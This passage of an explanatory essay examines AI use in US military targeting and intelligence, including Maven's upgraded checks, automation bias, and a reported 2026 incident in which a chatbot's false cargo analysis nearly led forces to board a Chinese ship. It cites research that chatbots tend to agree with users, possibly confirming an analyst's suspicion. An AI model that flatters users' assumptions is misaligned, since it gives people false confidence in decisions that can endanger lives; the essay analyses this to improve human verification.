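Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has also upgraded Maven, and Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that the system should now recheck the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. Some targeting specialists interviewed by the Los Angeles Times had proposed a similar check, in which software would compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

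Using more AI to catch errors can be a sound response to overreliance on AI. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are dangerously wrong and officers working alone catch half of them, leaving ten. If software catches 90 percent of the errors and officers go on checking as before, one remains. If officers stop checking altogether because they trust the software, two remain. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 90 percent.

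The software will do much worse than that if it checks a target against the data that produced it. A program that compares the Minab entry with MIDB will find a match. It needs a separate source, such as a recent image or a public map, for the same reason that NORAD's officers in 1979 needed satellite data to learn that the attack on their screens was not real. Even then, some errors will not show up in any source, as when a family moves into an abandoned barracks that no map lists as a home.

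Before the change, an officer looking at an old entry had at least some reason to question it. The new checks report only problems, so the absence of an alert could mean either that the software found a recent image and saw nothing unusual or that it found no recent image. Showing the date and source of the last check would let her distinguish the two. It is not publicly known whether the upgraded Maven shows this information, or whether anyone has measured how many errors the new checks catch.

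Central Command could have changed its procedures without changing the software, for example by requiring commanders to vet every target near a town. The reported changes include some tighter procedures like this, but the details are not public. Shanahan told Albergotti there would be a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". That risk depends partly on whether the military uses the time it saves for harder cases or for a longer list of targets.

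### The report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to the intelligence report, which circulated in the spring during the war with Iran, the ship was in the Middle East and carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

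CNN's four sources traced the false report to an analyst at Special Operations Command. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, and that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which the military circulated.

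Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026).

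One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement. China might have responded to a boarding only with a protest, and American forces might have found harmless cargo and apologised. But an armed search of a Chinese ship on a false accusation, during another war, would have risked escalation.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not give the ship's destination either. Keating points out that the public doesn't know exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the mistake. No one has named the chatbot. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, so the account comes only from CNN's four anonymous sources.

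### What the analyst and the commanders could have checked

Keating says the analyst's report appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That is a reasonable description, since the analyst had the underlying intelligence and passed on the chatbot's conclusion without detecting the error. If the manifest contradicted that conclusion, this was a commission error. If the manifest was vague, or listed machine parts with several possible uses, the analyst may have had no clear evidence against the conclusion, and the mistake would have been to report a guess as a finding.

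Research on chatbots suggests how this could happen to a competent person. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. Some rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gives them false confidence. If an analyst already suspected the ship and asked whether its cargo could be nuclear, the chatbot might therefore have agreed. It is not known whether this analyst did so.

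The commanders, by contrast, received a report that looked like any other, and there is no sign that they knew a chatbot had supplied the conclusion. People can't rely too much on an aid they don't know about. The commanders relied on the analyst and on the usual format, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources. Using AI to format the report may have done as much damage as using it to reach the conclusion, because the formatting removed signs that might have made a reader suspicious.

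Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who began her career as an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who failed to mention the uncertainty in their data or to ask where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. Whether or not an analyst used AI, a commander can ask which intercept or document supports the claim, and an analyst who has only a chatbot's paragraph won't be able to answer.

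This question matters most for rare findings. Very few ships carry parts for a nuclear weapon, so even a chatbot that seldom misreads a manifest could produce more false reports of such cargo than true ones, as with Patriot's "hostile" labels. The commander would see only the alarming results, because nobody circulates reports of ordinary cargo. She could not tell from one report how many manifests analysts had run through the chatbot.

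The officials who halted the boarding went back to the underlying information, a step that the experiments on automation bias support. They had hours or days to do this because a cargo ship moves slowly, but they looked only after aircraft had taken off. An earlier check would have wasted less effort and would not have depended on someone becoming curious in time.

Sources told CNN that parts of the military use different AI tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to put leading AI models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian personnel. A standard could require analysts to mark any conclusion that came from a model and attach the supporting document, which would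 have given the commanders a reason to open the manifest before they sent the aircraft.

Sources told CNN that comparable errors had happened before, but did not say how many. The military has not published how many intelligence reports its analysts now write with AI. Without both numbers, nobody outside the military can tell whether AI-assisted reports are wrong more often than reports people write alone.
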